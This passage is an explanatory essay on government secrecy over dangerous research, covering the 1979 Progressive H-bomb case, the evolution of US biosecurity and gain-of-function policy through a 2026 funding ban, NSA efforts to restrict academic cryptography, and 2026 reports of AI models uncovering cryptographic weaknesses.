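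Bethe and Ray Kidder, a Livermore weapons designer who was the defence's leading expert, argued in private letters during the case about whether anyone would piece the secret together from published articles. *The 1979 Bethe - Kidder Correspondence* (Morland, 2002) contains the letters. Kidder had sent Bethe several articles, and both agreed that none of them gave away the secret on its own. But Kidder thought that any government seriously interested in H-bombs would set up a competent team to search the literature, and that the team was certain to work out the answer. He wrote that officials could not call the secret vital and also assume that foreign governments would look for it like amateurs.

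Bethe accepted that some governments would set up such teams. He was more worried about countries such as South Africa and Argentina, whose scientists might not be quite good enough to find the main idea on their own. France had excellent scientists and still took most of a decade to get from its first atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb. Bethe also doubted that foreign spies could repeat Morland's research, because the factories would not have let them in. Kidder pointed him to a secret 1977 letter in which a Livermore official reported that scientists abroad already knew one of the classified ideas. Bethe called this a slow leak and said the article would be a blow-out.

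In his last note to Kidder, which is handwritten and undated, Bethe wrote that Kidder was right about two of the published articles. Kidder takes this as a concession that the secret was already out. He may be reading too much into it, because he had made only narrow points about those two articles in the letter Bethe was answering, and Bethe still disagreed with him about France.

The compilation argument is strongest where many people could use the finished product but few could assemble it. Kidder's best reply was that only a country that can already build an atomic bomb can use the idea behind the hydrogen bomb, and such a country has capable physicists. Secrecy might still slow the weakest of these countries, as Bethe hoped. But the rule is also very hard for writers to obey, because no one could list every forbidden combination of facts that are each legal to publish. DeVolpi and colleagues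 conclude that national security gives no good reason to apply the Act to things people deduce from public information.

### How the case collapsed

In May 1979 a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a Livermore weapons report on an open shelf in the Los Alamos library and mailed copies to newspapers. The government had declassified it by mistake, along with a second report, and both had been available for several years. The two sides agreed in June that the second report revealed what the government had called the essential secret.

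When the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, he refused in a second opinion, *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (June 1979), holding that an official error had not put the reports into the public domain. He relied on *Knopf v. Colby*, in which an appeals court had held that classified information is not public until the government officially discloses it. But that case concerned a former CIA officer who, unlike Morland, had signed a secrecy agreement.

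The ruling also had little to do with whether the secret was safe. Warren admitted he could not tell whether foreign agents had read the reports. In March he had said the government must justify the restraint, but now he treated this uncertainty as a reason to keep the restraint in place. He dismissed the newspaper and magazine articles the defence had collected as vague speculation, unlike Morland's accurate and complete account. By the autumn, according to the magazine's own *Wrestling with Leviathan* (1979), the record contained more than twenty-five publications and broadcasts that stated at least one of the key concepts.

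The Seventh Circuit Court of Appeals and the Supreme Court both refused to speed up the case, and the appeals court did not hear it until mid-September. By then the government was also arguing that the First Amendment does not protect technical information at all. The *Chicago Tribune*, a conservative newspaper, called this particularly disturbing in an age when so many public disputes are technical.

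Meanwhile Charles Hansen, a 32-year-old computer programmer in California, had been running a contest to design a hydrogen bomb from public sources. The winner would be the first entrant whose design the Energy Department classified. Hansen had not seen Morland's article. He described his conclusions in an eighteen-page letter to Senator Charles Percy, partly to show how much an amateur could work out. The department classified the letter and obtained an order to stop the *Daily Californian*, a student newspaper in Berkeley, from printing it.

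On 16 September the *Madison Press Connection* printed the letter anyway, in an eight-page special edition. Time's *Printing atomic "secrets"* puts the newspaper's circulation at 11,398. The government announced the next day that it would drop its cases against *The Progressive* and the *Daily Californian*, because the secret was out. The *Chicago Tribune* printed the whole letter on 18 September.

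DeVolpi and colleagues suspect that the government was glad of an excuse to drop the case before an appeals court ruled on the born-secret doctrine. Morland points out that Hansen's letter contained obvious errors, and the government had spent months arguing that incomplete accounts did no harm. But Robert Gillette, a *Los Angeles Times* reporter, wrote that the letter seemed to go far beyond anything previously published. The letter may have been both a convenient excuse and a significant new disclosure.

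*The Progressive* ran Morland's article unchanged in its November 1979 issue. The Justice Department investigated possible crimes in both cases and announced in September 1980 that it would not prosecute anyone.

### What precedent remains

The case left one district judge's opinion granting a preliminary injunction, not a final judgment. Oakes records that the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal, but the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc.* states that the court vacated the injunction. Either way, no appeals court decided whether Warren was right or whether Congress can make a private citizen's ideas secret from birth. The opinion binds no other court, so the encyclopedia's claim that it still provides precedent is true only in the sense that lawyers can cite it and a later judge may find it persuasive.

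People who favour restrictions can still take some encouragement from the case. The judge said he was reluctant to restrain the press, but he did so when he believed that lives were at stake on a huge scale, and his order stayed in force for six months. Anthony Lewis, a *New York Times* columnist who deplored the order, warned that other administrations and courts could use it as a precedent. The higher courts' refusal to hurry is weaker evidence, because we cannot infer from it how they would have ruled.

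The same events suggest that such orders do not work for long. Warren's injunction could not stop Hansen, who had worked independently, or the newspapers that printed his letter. The lawsuit also revealed information. DeVolpi and colleagues note that nobody outside the weapons programme could have known Morland was broadly right until government witnesses swore to it in public. Morland then corrected his mistakes using court papers the government had released, and published a page of corrections in December. In its motion to end the case, the government said some of its secret filings were more sensitive than the article, according to *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks* (1979).

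But this secret was unusually hard to keep. It was more than twenty-five years old, the government had put it on a library shelf, and physicists in several countries already understood much of the science. An injunction might protect a newer discovery for longer if few people could reproduce it.

Publication may also have mattered less than Warren feared. Gary Milhollin, an expert on nuclear proliferation, argued in the Wisconsin Project's *Seminal Issues as Viewed through the Lens of The Progressive Case* that designing an atomic bomb is easier than making the plutonium or enriched uranium for it, which took 80 to 90 per cent of the effort in the wartime American project. Libya later obtained a workable atomic bomb design from A. Q. Khan's smuggling network, but it mainly needed Khan's centrifuges. A country that wanted a hydrogen bomb would also have to make plutonium or enriched uranium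 first, and Morland's article could not help with that.

The Energy Department was more cautious in a similar dispute in 2015. Its reviewers objected to parts of *Building the H Bomb*, a memoir by the physicist Kenneth Ford, but History News Network reported that they did not try to stop its publication. News of the dispute made the book Amazon's bestseller in nuclear physics.

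## How is dangerous biology research overseen?

No American law makes biological findings secret from the moment they exist, the way the Atomic Energy Act does for bomb designs. A scientist who learns how a virus could become more dangerous can normally publish the finding unless the government has classified it. For oversight, the United States relies mainly on the agencies that fund the research, the universities that host it and the journals that publish it, any of which can object.

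Under a separate law, the Federal Select Agent Program requires laboratories that hold any of several dozen listed pathogens and toxins to register with the government, and the FBI runs background checks on the people who handle them. The programme applies to private companies as well as universities, but it mostly regulates the pathogens and toxins themselves, not what scientists write about them.

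### Why research stays open by default

The main rule on scientific information dates from September 1985, when President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). Officials feared that the Soviet Union was collecting American research. But a National Academies panel had concluded in 1982 that universities were a minor source of leaks and that the United States gained more from open research than it lost.

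Under NSDD-189, fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible. Fundamental research means basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. If national security requires control, the government must classify the work. It may not otherwise restrict how scientists conduct or report federally funded fundamental research, unless a statute allows it. The Bush administration reaffirmed the directive in November 2001, weeks after someone mailed anthrax to politicians and journalists.

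Classification works poorly for biology because few life scientists have security clearances. Officials would also have to act before results spread, and biologists often present findings at conferences months before publishing them. Funding conditions avoid most of these problems, because an agency that declines to pay for an experiment has not censored anyone. Grant conditions on reporting results are harder to reconcile with NSDD-189, so officials have usually requested changes to papers instead of ordering them.

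### The Fink report and the advisory board

In 2001 Australian scientists working on pest control reported that they had unintentionally made a mouse virus much deadlier, even to vaccinated animals. That paper and that year's anthrax letters led the National Academies to set up a committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink. Its 2004 report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved review before they began, such as those that would make a vaccine ineffective or help a pathogen spread.

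The committee wanted scientists to do most of the oversight themselves, with university biosafety committees screening proposals and journal editors deciding what to print. Editors of leading journals had already agreed in 2003 that they would occasionally have to change or reject a paper whose potential harm outweighed its benefit, though they have rarely done so.

The Fink committee also proposed an expert board to advise the government, which created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) in 2004. The National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, says in *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)* that the board has up to 25 voting members, from fields that include microbiology, law enforcement and scientific publishing. The board can only advise. In 2005 it supported publication of two papers on the reconstructed 1918 influenza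 virus, which had killed tens of millions of people.

### The bird-flu papers of 2011–12

The board's hardest case came six years later. H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Two teams with NIH funding, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, separately produced versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for humans. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. No federal policy had required anyone to weigh the risk of misuse before NIH funded the work.

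In December 2011 the government announced that the NSABB had recommended **redaction**, meaning that the journals should print the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Classification was hardly an option, since one of the teams was Dutch and Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in Malta. The journals were willing to remove the details if the government set up a way to give the full papers to scientists who needed them, for example to recognise dangerous changes in viruses found in poultry.

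Nobody managed to set up a system for sharing the full papers only with vetted scientists. Someone would have had to decide which scientists qualified, check them in dozens of countries and stop them from passing the papers on. American export rules exempt research that scientists are free to publish, so sending the withheld details to a foreign laboratory might have required a licence. The countries with the worst outbreaks had also been supplying virus samples under an international agreement concluded only months earlier, and they expected to share in the results. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting concluded that vetted sharing was not practical in the time available and favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

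The NSABB met again at the end of March to consider revised versions of the papers. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Fouchier had made clearer that his virus did not kill the ferrets that caught it through the air, and officials had briefed the board on the benefits for disease surveillance. The lack of any workable way to share redacted details also influenced the vote. One dissenter, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained that the organisers had arranged the meeting to produce that result. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

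This episode is evidence that officials cannot improvise managed access once manuscripts are in circulation. It is weaker evidence that scientists cannot keep biological findings secret, though people often cite it as proof of that, because a vetting system set up beforehand might have worked, at least for a while. A third of the board members who voted still opposed releasing Fouchier's paper, and the board did not decide that the details were harmless.

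### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government could require Fouchier to get a licence before sending the final version of his manuscript to *Science*, in Washington, a legal power that American officials lacked. European Union rules on dual-use goods require a licence to export technology connected with listed pathogens, and the government decided that the manuscript counted as such technology. Fouchier first threatened to publish without a licence, then applied for one under protest, and the government granted it in April 2012.

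His employer, Erasmus Medical Center, went to court to establish that he had never needed an export licence. The EU rules exempt basic scientific research and information already in the public domain. In September 2013 a Dutch district court read both exemptions narrowly and ruled for the government. The European Society for Virology protested to the European Commission that the ruling would burden ordinary research. In July 2015 an appeals court set the decision aside on procedural grounds, without deciding whether a scientific paper needs one.

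The Dutch approach was much closer to a prior restraint than anything the Americans tried, because if the government had refused Fouchier a licence, it would have been a crime for him to send his paper. It was also uneven, since Kawaoka had similar findings but needed no licence under American rules, which exempt fundamental research. The district court's reasoning would have given European governments a veto over many microbiology papers, but they have not regularly used such a power.

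### The botulinum sequence

A smaller redaction in 2013 went better. Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon of the California Department of Public Health reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known. Existing antitoxins did not seem to work against it. After consulting federal agencies, they withheld the toxin's genetic sequence from their papers in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* and said they would release it once a treatment was available.

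By 2015 other researchers had found that an existing antitoxin neutralised the toxin and had concluded that it was a hybrid of known types. The sequence was public by then.

This redaction was easier than the H5N1 one in almost every way. One laboratory had found the toxin in one patient, and the sensitive part was a single sequence that could be removed without spoiling the rest of the paper. The researchers wanted to withhold it and had named the condition for releasing it. But secrecy had a drawback here too, because outside scientists could not check the alarming claim about antitoxins until they had the sequence or the strain. As a result, a mistaken belief in an untreatable toxin probably lasted longer. The question of how long such findings should stay secret also arises for nuclear information and AI.

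### How the rules changed after H5N1

The government issued its first policy on dual-use research of concern on 29 March 2012, as the NSABB was meeting on the revised papers. The policy required federal agencies to look for such research in the work they funded. A project needed closer scrutiny if it used any of 15 listed agents, such as the organisms that cause anthrax, plague and smallpox, and might have any of seven effects, such as making the agent more harmful or resistant to treatment. If an agency could not reduce the risk enough by changing the project, it could ask the researchers to redact their papers voluntarily, classify the work or stop funding it. A 2014 policy, which took effect a year later, required universities to set up their own review panels.

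The list was short enough for scientists to know whether it applied to them, but it missed a great deal, including all coronaviruses. After a series of accidents at federal laboratories in 2014, the White House paused funding for some **gain-of-function research** on influenza and the SARS and MERS coronaviruses. Such research gives an organism new or stronger abilities.

The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services introduced a special funding review. NIH staff would refer any project they expected to create or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, roughly a germ that an experiment has made more likely to start a pandemic. A panel at the department would advise on whether to fund it. The panel met in private and received only three or four projects in its first five years. The number may have been low because NIH funded little research of this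 kind, but critics suspected that NIH was failing to refer cases.

Some evidence supports the critics. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes how an informal NIH committee discussed in 2016, during the pause, whether a project involving the Wuhan Institute of Virology needed stricter scrutiny, but relied on assumptions and let it proceed. U.S. Right to Know campaigns against this kind of research, so its judgement of the emails is not neutral. But the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, also found in January 2023 that the department's standard for referring projects was too vague to ensure consistent decisions.

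In May 2024 the White House issued a single policy to replace the 2012, 2014 and 2017 rules, as NIH explained in its instructions to grant holders. The policy covered many more agents than those rules did and divided the research into two categories, dual-use research of concern and research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. It also barred federal funding for either category in seven countries, including China, Russia and Iran, according to *NIH’s Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research* (West and Bohn, 2025).

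Universities had a year to prepare for the 2024 policy. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The Congressional Research Service (2025) pointed out that it was unclear whether the older policies still governed, in the meantime, research that the 2024 policy would have covered.

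The order also stopped some work immediately. NIH announced in its *Implementation Update* (June 2025) that it would terminate or suspend dangerous gain-of-function projects. According to the University of Maine's summary, NIH would end support for projects in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend the others at least until the new policy was in place.

### What is in force in December 2026

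The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, was released on 28 July, nearly eleven months late. It replaces the 2024 policy and its predecessors. Under the earlier rules, officials reviewed certain experiments closely before deciding whether to fund them. The new policy bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research outright. Cobb (2026) notes in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that it also replaces the limited list of pathogens with a test based on what the research could lead to.

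| Policy | Research it singles out | Who reviews it | Strongest response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 and 2014 | Seven effects in 15 listed agents | Funding agency and, from 2015, the university | Classify the work or end its funding |
| 2017 | Enhanced potential pandemic pathogens | A health department panel | Refuse funding |
| 2024 | A longer list of agents, plus pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential | University and funding agency, with a department-level review for the second group | Refuse funding |
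| 2026 | Seven outcomes in any biological agent, if the consequences could be serious | University, funding agency and one government-wide body | Automatic funding ban for dangerous work; up to five years without federal life-science money for violations |

The policy is in force, but much of what agencies need to apply it is new or unfinished. They had 90 days to create the government-wide review body. The policy gives two deadlines for agencies' detailed guidance, 120 days in one place and 180 in another. NIH is working to the shorter one, which fell on 17 November. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes with entries up to 16 November, still described NIH's requirements as forthcoming.

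Projects that NIH has flagged remain suspended until both the guidance and the review body exist, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The 2025 suspension has therefore affected the scientists on those projects more than the new review process has. The Select Agent Program and export control regulations continue unchanged.

### One project's path through review

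Suppose a university microbiologist wants NIH money to study how tuberculosis bacteria become resistant to a drug. The microbiologist must first check the proposal against seven outcomes:

- making the agent more harmful
- disrupting immunity or making a vaccine less effective
- making the agent resist treatment or evade detection
- making it more stable, easier to transmit or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it infects
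- making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it
- creating or reconstructing an extinct or eradicated agent

The agent can be almost any microbe, infectious material or biologically derived toxin that can cause harm. The first outcome also covers **mirror organisms**, hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life, which some scientists fear could threaten all living things. Researchers have done only preparatory work so far, so the ban is in place before anyone has made one.

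Drug resistance is on the list, but the research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals. If it meets that condition and seeks one of the listed outcomes, achieves it or has a substantial risk of achieving it, it is dangerous gain-of-function research and no agency may fund it. If it only could lead to the outcome, with a likelihood experts would consider more than trivial, it is "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research and an agency may fund it after review. Many cases will depend on the line between a non-trivial chance and a substantial risk, and the policy does not put a number on either.

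The microbiologist declares in writing which description fits the project. If the project might qualify, a university panel of at least five experts helps prepare an initial analysis of risks and benefits. A designated university official then certifies the application. NIH checks the declaration and can decide that it is wrong.

If NIH is seriously considering the grant, the microbiologist and the university panel write a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan must change the experiment as needed to keep it out of the forbidden category. It can also require tighter cybersecurity, limits on who may enter the laboratory or receive its materials, and advance notice to journals before the scientist submits a paper. The policy also lists "other information sharing management", a phrase that could cover almost anything. A requirement to withhold unclassified results would go further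 than notifying a journal and would be difficult to reconcile with NSDD-189.

The plan and assessment go to the government-wide body, which should respond within 90 days. In a public health emergency, or for research critical to national security, senior officials can ask for a review within 30 days instead. The body is officially called the independent third-party review body, though federal agencies set it up and its members include officials. It makes a recommendation, and NIH decides. The university can also stop the project earlier by refusing to certify it.

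If the project goes ahead, the university panel checks it at least once a year. If the bacteria unexpectedly acquire one of the listed properties in a way that may make the work dangerous gain-of-function research, the microbiologist must stop at once and tell NIH within 24 hours. Failure to recognise and report this can cost the scientist and the university their federal life-science funding for up to five years. The policy also makes compliance a condition of payment under the False Claims Act, a fraud law that lets the government recover three times its losses. Each year, the review body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that work is harmless, to catch any that are wrong.

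A university that depends on federal grants has strong reasons to be cautious and may refuse projects that the policy would allow. NIH can cut off funding far more easily than prosecutors could prove a crime under the Atomic Energy Act.

### Private and foreign research

The same pressure has little effect on a company that takes no federal money. The policy "strongly" encourages such companies to adopt equivalent oversight and warns that not doing so may affect their eligibility for future funding, but a business that never plans to apply can ignore this. Universities with federal life-science funding, by contrast, must assess all their life-science research, including privately funded projects, and each year report to their main funding agency any that may qualify.

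The U.S. Government acknowledges in a footnote to its policy that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research by American organisations would take further legislation. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a report from an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, notes that an interagency group will explore rules for private work. Purely computational research, even if it designs new organisms, also falls outside the ban unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern.

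Oversight has depended heavily on who pays for the research. In 2017 it emerged that a Canadian university team had recreated horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, with money from an American drug company that hoped to develop a vaccine. The project fell outside the American dual-use policies for three separate reasons: the laboratory was foreign, the money was private and horsepox was not one of the 15 listed agents. The journal *PLOS ONE* published the work in 2018 after its own dual-use review.

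In 2022 Boston University scientists described a hybrid coronavirus they had made. NIH officials complained that nobody had told them in advance. The university answered that it did not have to, because NIH had not directly funded the work. The new reporting duty should lead a university to report an experiment like this, but only if it recognises that the experiment qualifies.

The American government has some influence over foreign laboratories because they also want NIH grants. The NSABB reviewed research done in Rotterdam, for example, because the NIH had funded it. The new policy bans federal funding for all life-science research in countries of concern, and allows it in other countries only if their laboratories meet American safety standards. But funding conditions don't bind laboratories that rely on their own government's money. In 2013, a year after the H5N1 papers appeared, a team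 in Harbin funded by China published work on hybrid bird-flu viruses that some Western scientists condemned as reckless. Cutting off American grants may even weaken American influence over the laboratories that worry American officials most, since those laboratories would then lose no funding by ignoring the rules.

The government is trying to control some of the materials as well. A new national policy will require federally funded scientists to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders. Harvard Medical School gives the NIH deadline as 13 July 2027. Screening could stop a person who has a dangerous sequence from getting the physical DNA, so it would help even after publication. But this policy has the same gap, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative points out in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

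### Too strict, too weak or too vague?

Many infectious-disease researchers think the 2026 policy will do more harm than good. They worry that limits on carefully regulated work will leave the country less ready for outbreaks (Martonicz, 2026, *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?*). Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the government should pay for safer facilities and better training instead of banning research that could help detect and treat disease.

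The Chinese news site Huxiu (2026) carried a report that 40 projects had been suspended since 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis kills over a million people a year, but it spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it, so it is unlikely to cause the sudden pandemic that most people fear from this research. Some of the other suspended projects concerned antibodies. The projects may resume once NIH has reviewed them, but a laboratory can lose its staff if its grant is on hold for more than a year.

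Supporters of the ban reply that the old system left the decision to people who wanted the research to go ahead. A funding agency had to flag its own projects, using criteria that it also interpreted. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say* adds that scientists have not explained the benefits of creating more dangerous viruses very well. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director presents the ban as the first explicit prohibition on work that could endanger American lives.

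Carrie Wolinetz, a former NIH official, told a Senate committee that the earlier rules were imperfect but arguably the most rigorous in the world, and that other governments had drawn on them (Wolinetz, 2024). That may well be true, but the system still referred only a few projects for its most serious review. The low number is hard to interpret because NIH published too little for outsiders to work out how many projects should have gone to the panel.

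The two camps partly agree that the policy is vague. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some advocates of tighter regulation fear the wording will complicate the rules. One of them, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, thinks the policy could turn out either too loose or too strict, according to Huxiu. By contrast, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), presents the policy as "a single, clear standard" that replaces several subjective ones.

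The policy's text mostly supports the critics. Under one footnote, for instance, reviewers are to weigh the benefits for new medicines against the possible harm, but the policy offers no way to fund dangerous gain-of-function research however large the benefits. It also defines a risk mitigation plan as one that does not allow "potential" dangerous research to proceed, although elsewhere it requires such a plan for that research to proceed. NIH's guidance could resolve both points. The older list of 15 agents was clearer, but a scientist could comply with it and still do something very dangerous with an unlisted virus.

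Some members of the U.S. Congress want to take the decision away from the funding agencies. The *Risky Research Review Act*, a Senate bill drafted in 2024, would create an independent nine-member board appointed by the president. The board too would review only federally funded research.

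## Was nuclear-style secrecy ever tried on cryptography?

The NSA asked for nuclear-style powers over cryptography in 1978, but Congress never granted them. That October its director, Vice Admiral Bobby Inman, gave the journal *Science* the first press interview by any head of the agency. He indicated he would like authority similar to the Atomic Energy Act, under which the government could classify the work of any American. The idea returned in late 2026, after AI models found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. According to anonymous sources, the NSA is now considering rules that would achieve part of what Inman wanted.

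### The secrecy orders of 1978

The NSA breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, and it worried that academic research would make both jobs harder. According to the 1980 report of the House Committee on Government Operations, the agency feared that published research would lead foreign governments to adopt codes it could not break. It also feared that academics would discover the principles behind the American government's own codes, which would help other countries attack them.

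The NSA had little power to stop academic research on cryptography. In April 1977 two NSA officials visited the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funded such research, and suggested that a presidential directive gave the NSA control over all of it. The NSF officials replied that they had checked two years earlier and found that no directive covered research. Before leaving, one of the visitors said they would have to get a law passed. That July an NSA employee wrote to an engineers' professional society, threatening academics with prosecution under the export laws if they discussed their research. A Senate committee later found that he had acted on his own.

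One law, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, did reach private inventors. It requires the Patent Office to impose a secrecy order on a patent application if the head of a defence agency believes that disclosure would harm national security. In 1978 the NSA obtained orders on two private inventions. One was an encryption device that George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, had designed with NSF money. The other was a device for scrambling radio conversations that Carl Nicolai and three other inventors had built.

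Neither of the 1978 orders lasted. Davida's material had already appeared in print, and Inman called the Davida order a bureaucratic error by middle managers. He had approved the Nicolai order himself after his reviewers disagreed, on the principle that the agency should "err on the side of national security" when in doubt. By March 1980 the NSA had only seven secrecy orders in force, six covering inventions more than forty years old and one dating from 1967.

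Inman also denied that the NSA had interfered with Davida's academic freedom. He argued that people who apply for patents want to profit from their ideas, and that the government could not have imposed a secrecy order if Davida had published in a journal instead. This was true, but it showed how little the law could do, since it applied to inventors who sought patents and academics could avoid it by publishing first.

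### Inman's case for a new law

Inman said in a January 1979 speech that the NSA would not still be intercepting foreign messages unless it sometimes broke the codes. He argued that if talented American academics worked on the same problems, they would probably repeat some of the agency's successes and publish them, and the foreign governments would then improve their codes. As far as he knew, no law restricted the publication of private cryptography research inside the United States.

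He suggested that any new restriction cover only a "central core" of critical information. The government would have to prove its case to a judge, perhaps in a special court that could handle secrets, and would compensate anyone who lost money because of the restriction. This was much milder than the automatic secrecy of the Atomic Energy Act.

Inman's case was weakest on evidence. He said he could not describe the danger in detail without revealing secrets. At a House hearing in March 1980, he said that Congress's intelligence committee had seen documented cases in which publication had caused the country to lose vital information. That may have been true, but the academics whose work he wanted to restrict could not check it.

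Davida and David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, opposed Inman at the hearing. Inman had raised the possibility of restricting applications while leaving theory free. Davida replied that there is often little difference between the two in computer science, because a programmer with a microprocessor can turn a published procedure into a working encryption machine almost overnight. Kahn thought policing ideas was impossible and that trying would do the country more harm than good.

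Inman conceded that it would be "extraordinarily difficult" and would not work unless researchers agreed to it. He also said that the government had already examined every idea public researchers had produced, usually years earlier. His colleagues were more worried about what the same people might discover in ten years' time. They had reason to worry, because around 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful codebreaking method that IBM and the NSA had kept secret since the 1970s. But they worked in Israel, where an American secrecy law could not have stopped them.

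### The Justice Department's doubts

The munitions export rules already gave the government one possible way to restrict publication. They required a licence to send unpublished technical data on encryption devices abroad, and officials could argue that anyone who published such data was exporting it. In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel told the President's science adviser that the rules violated the First Amendment insofar as they imposed a prior restraint on cryptographic ideas developed by private scientists. But the office thought the government might be able to require review before publication if it wrote precise guidelines and gave authors proper procedural protections.

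Inman disagreed with the opinion and said it did not bind his agency. He relied on *United States v. Edler Industries*, a 1978 case in which an appeals court declined to strike down export controls on technical data about rocket and missile parts. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel replied that August that the case did not settle the matter, because blueprints for military equipment are different from cryptographic ideas. The following year, the department's lawyers cited *Edler* against *The Progressive* as proof that courts had upheld prior restraints on technical data, which suggests that the government's view of the Constitution depended partly on which secret it was trying to protect.

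The administration did not publish the 1978 opinion, but a House subcommittee released it in 1980. The release mattered because academics were by then negotiating with the NSA about restrictions that the government's own lawyers had questioned.

### Grants and voluntary review

Research funding gave the NSA another way to influence academics. In August 1980 the NSF told Leonard Adleman, co-inventor of the widely used RSA encryption system, that it would not fund parts of his latest proposal. Inman telephoned the next day to say the NSA wanted to fund them instead. Adleman said he would not accept the money because he did not know what would happen if the agency wanted to classify his results and he refused. Biology agencies later made funding conditions their main form of oversight, but they were already the scientists' usual funders. The NSA was trying to take over research that another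 agency supported, for reasons unrelated to the proposal's quality.

Meanwhile the American Council on Education, an association of universities, had set up a study group to look for a compromise. The group first met in March 1980, and its members included Davida and the NSA's top lawyer. In February 1981 it recommended voluntary review. Authors would send cryptography papers to the NSA before publishing them, and the agency could ask for changes, but authors could refuse.

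Davida was the only member to dissent. He argued that restraints were unnecessary and would hold back American research while work continued abroad, at a time when companies and individuals were starting to need encryption for the data on their computers. The NSA went ahead with the voluntary system, which gave it an early look at some papers but no power to stop any of them.

### What the House committee found

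The House Committee on Government Operations examined cryptography, invention secrecy and Restricted Data together in December 1980, while the study group was still at work. It found no law, policy or regulation to support the NSA's claims over cryptography research, and "no shred of evidence" that private ideas in the field were born classified. But it warned that regulations or agreements could give such ideas that status if Congress did nothing. It welcomed the study group's talks with the NSA, but said any agreement would have to protect constitutional rights. It also complained that the academics had accepted on faith that their work posed threats the NSA could not name.

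The committee was especially critical of invention secrecy. The armed services' patent board had requested more than 41,000 secrecy orders in forty years, and no court had reviewed whether one was appropriate. Inventors had filed only 29 compensation claims with the Defense Department since 1945. Congress had written the 1951 law for the emergency President Truman declared during the Korean War, and that emergency kept old orders in force until 1979 without new review.

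It recommended that Congress explain why the government needed such powers in peacetime. It also recommended holding agencies to a more demonstrable standard of harm, compensating inventors better, and considering whether the Patent Office should be able to refuse a request for a secrecy order. It said the NSA's director should decide personally whether to make such a request.

The committee made no recommendations on Restricted Data because it had not yet received newly released court papers from the *Progressive* case. Its report therefore shows only that the committee did not want cryptography to come under the nuclear rule by default, not that Congress thought born secrecy was right for nuclear weapons but wrong for cryptography.

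### What is confirmed about the 2026 discoveries

Researchers could therefore publish new cryptography freely, and by 2026 AI companies were doing the same. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that researchers had found with the company's Mythos Preview model. Neither attack affected any system in use. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents, and the other worked against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type.

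The cryptographer Matthew Green welcomed this sort of research in a comment that Willison (2026) reproduced. The industry was already replacing older encryption with **post-quantum cryptography**, which should also resist future quantum computers. Green thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because it could test the new methods while people were still choosing among them.

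The next discoveries affected encryption already in use, and the companies did not publish them. On 2 December three US agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current cryptography. In a joint statement on the NSA's website, the agencies said that recent AI advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to it. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA separately told operators of the government's most sensitive networks that same day to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that this second notice described the discoveries and quantum computing together as a significant threat, and that British officials confirmed that the undisclosed discovery was real.

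In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that each company had independently discovered weaknesses in some widely used internet cryptography while its researchers were testing unreleased models. The mathematics itself is flawed, so the weaknesses have always existed. They do not affect the official American post-quantum standards. The companies reported them to the government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when.

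They are not naming the affected systems or publishing their methods. They have also restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Both plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than intended.

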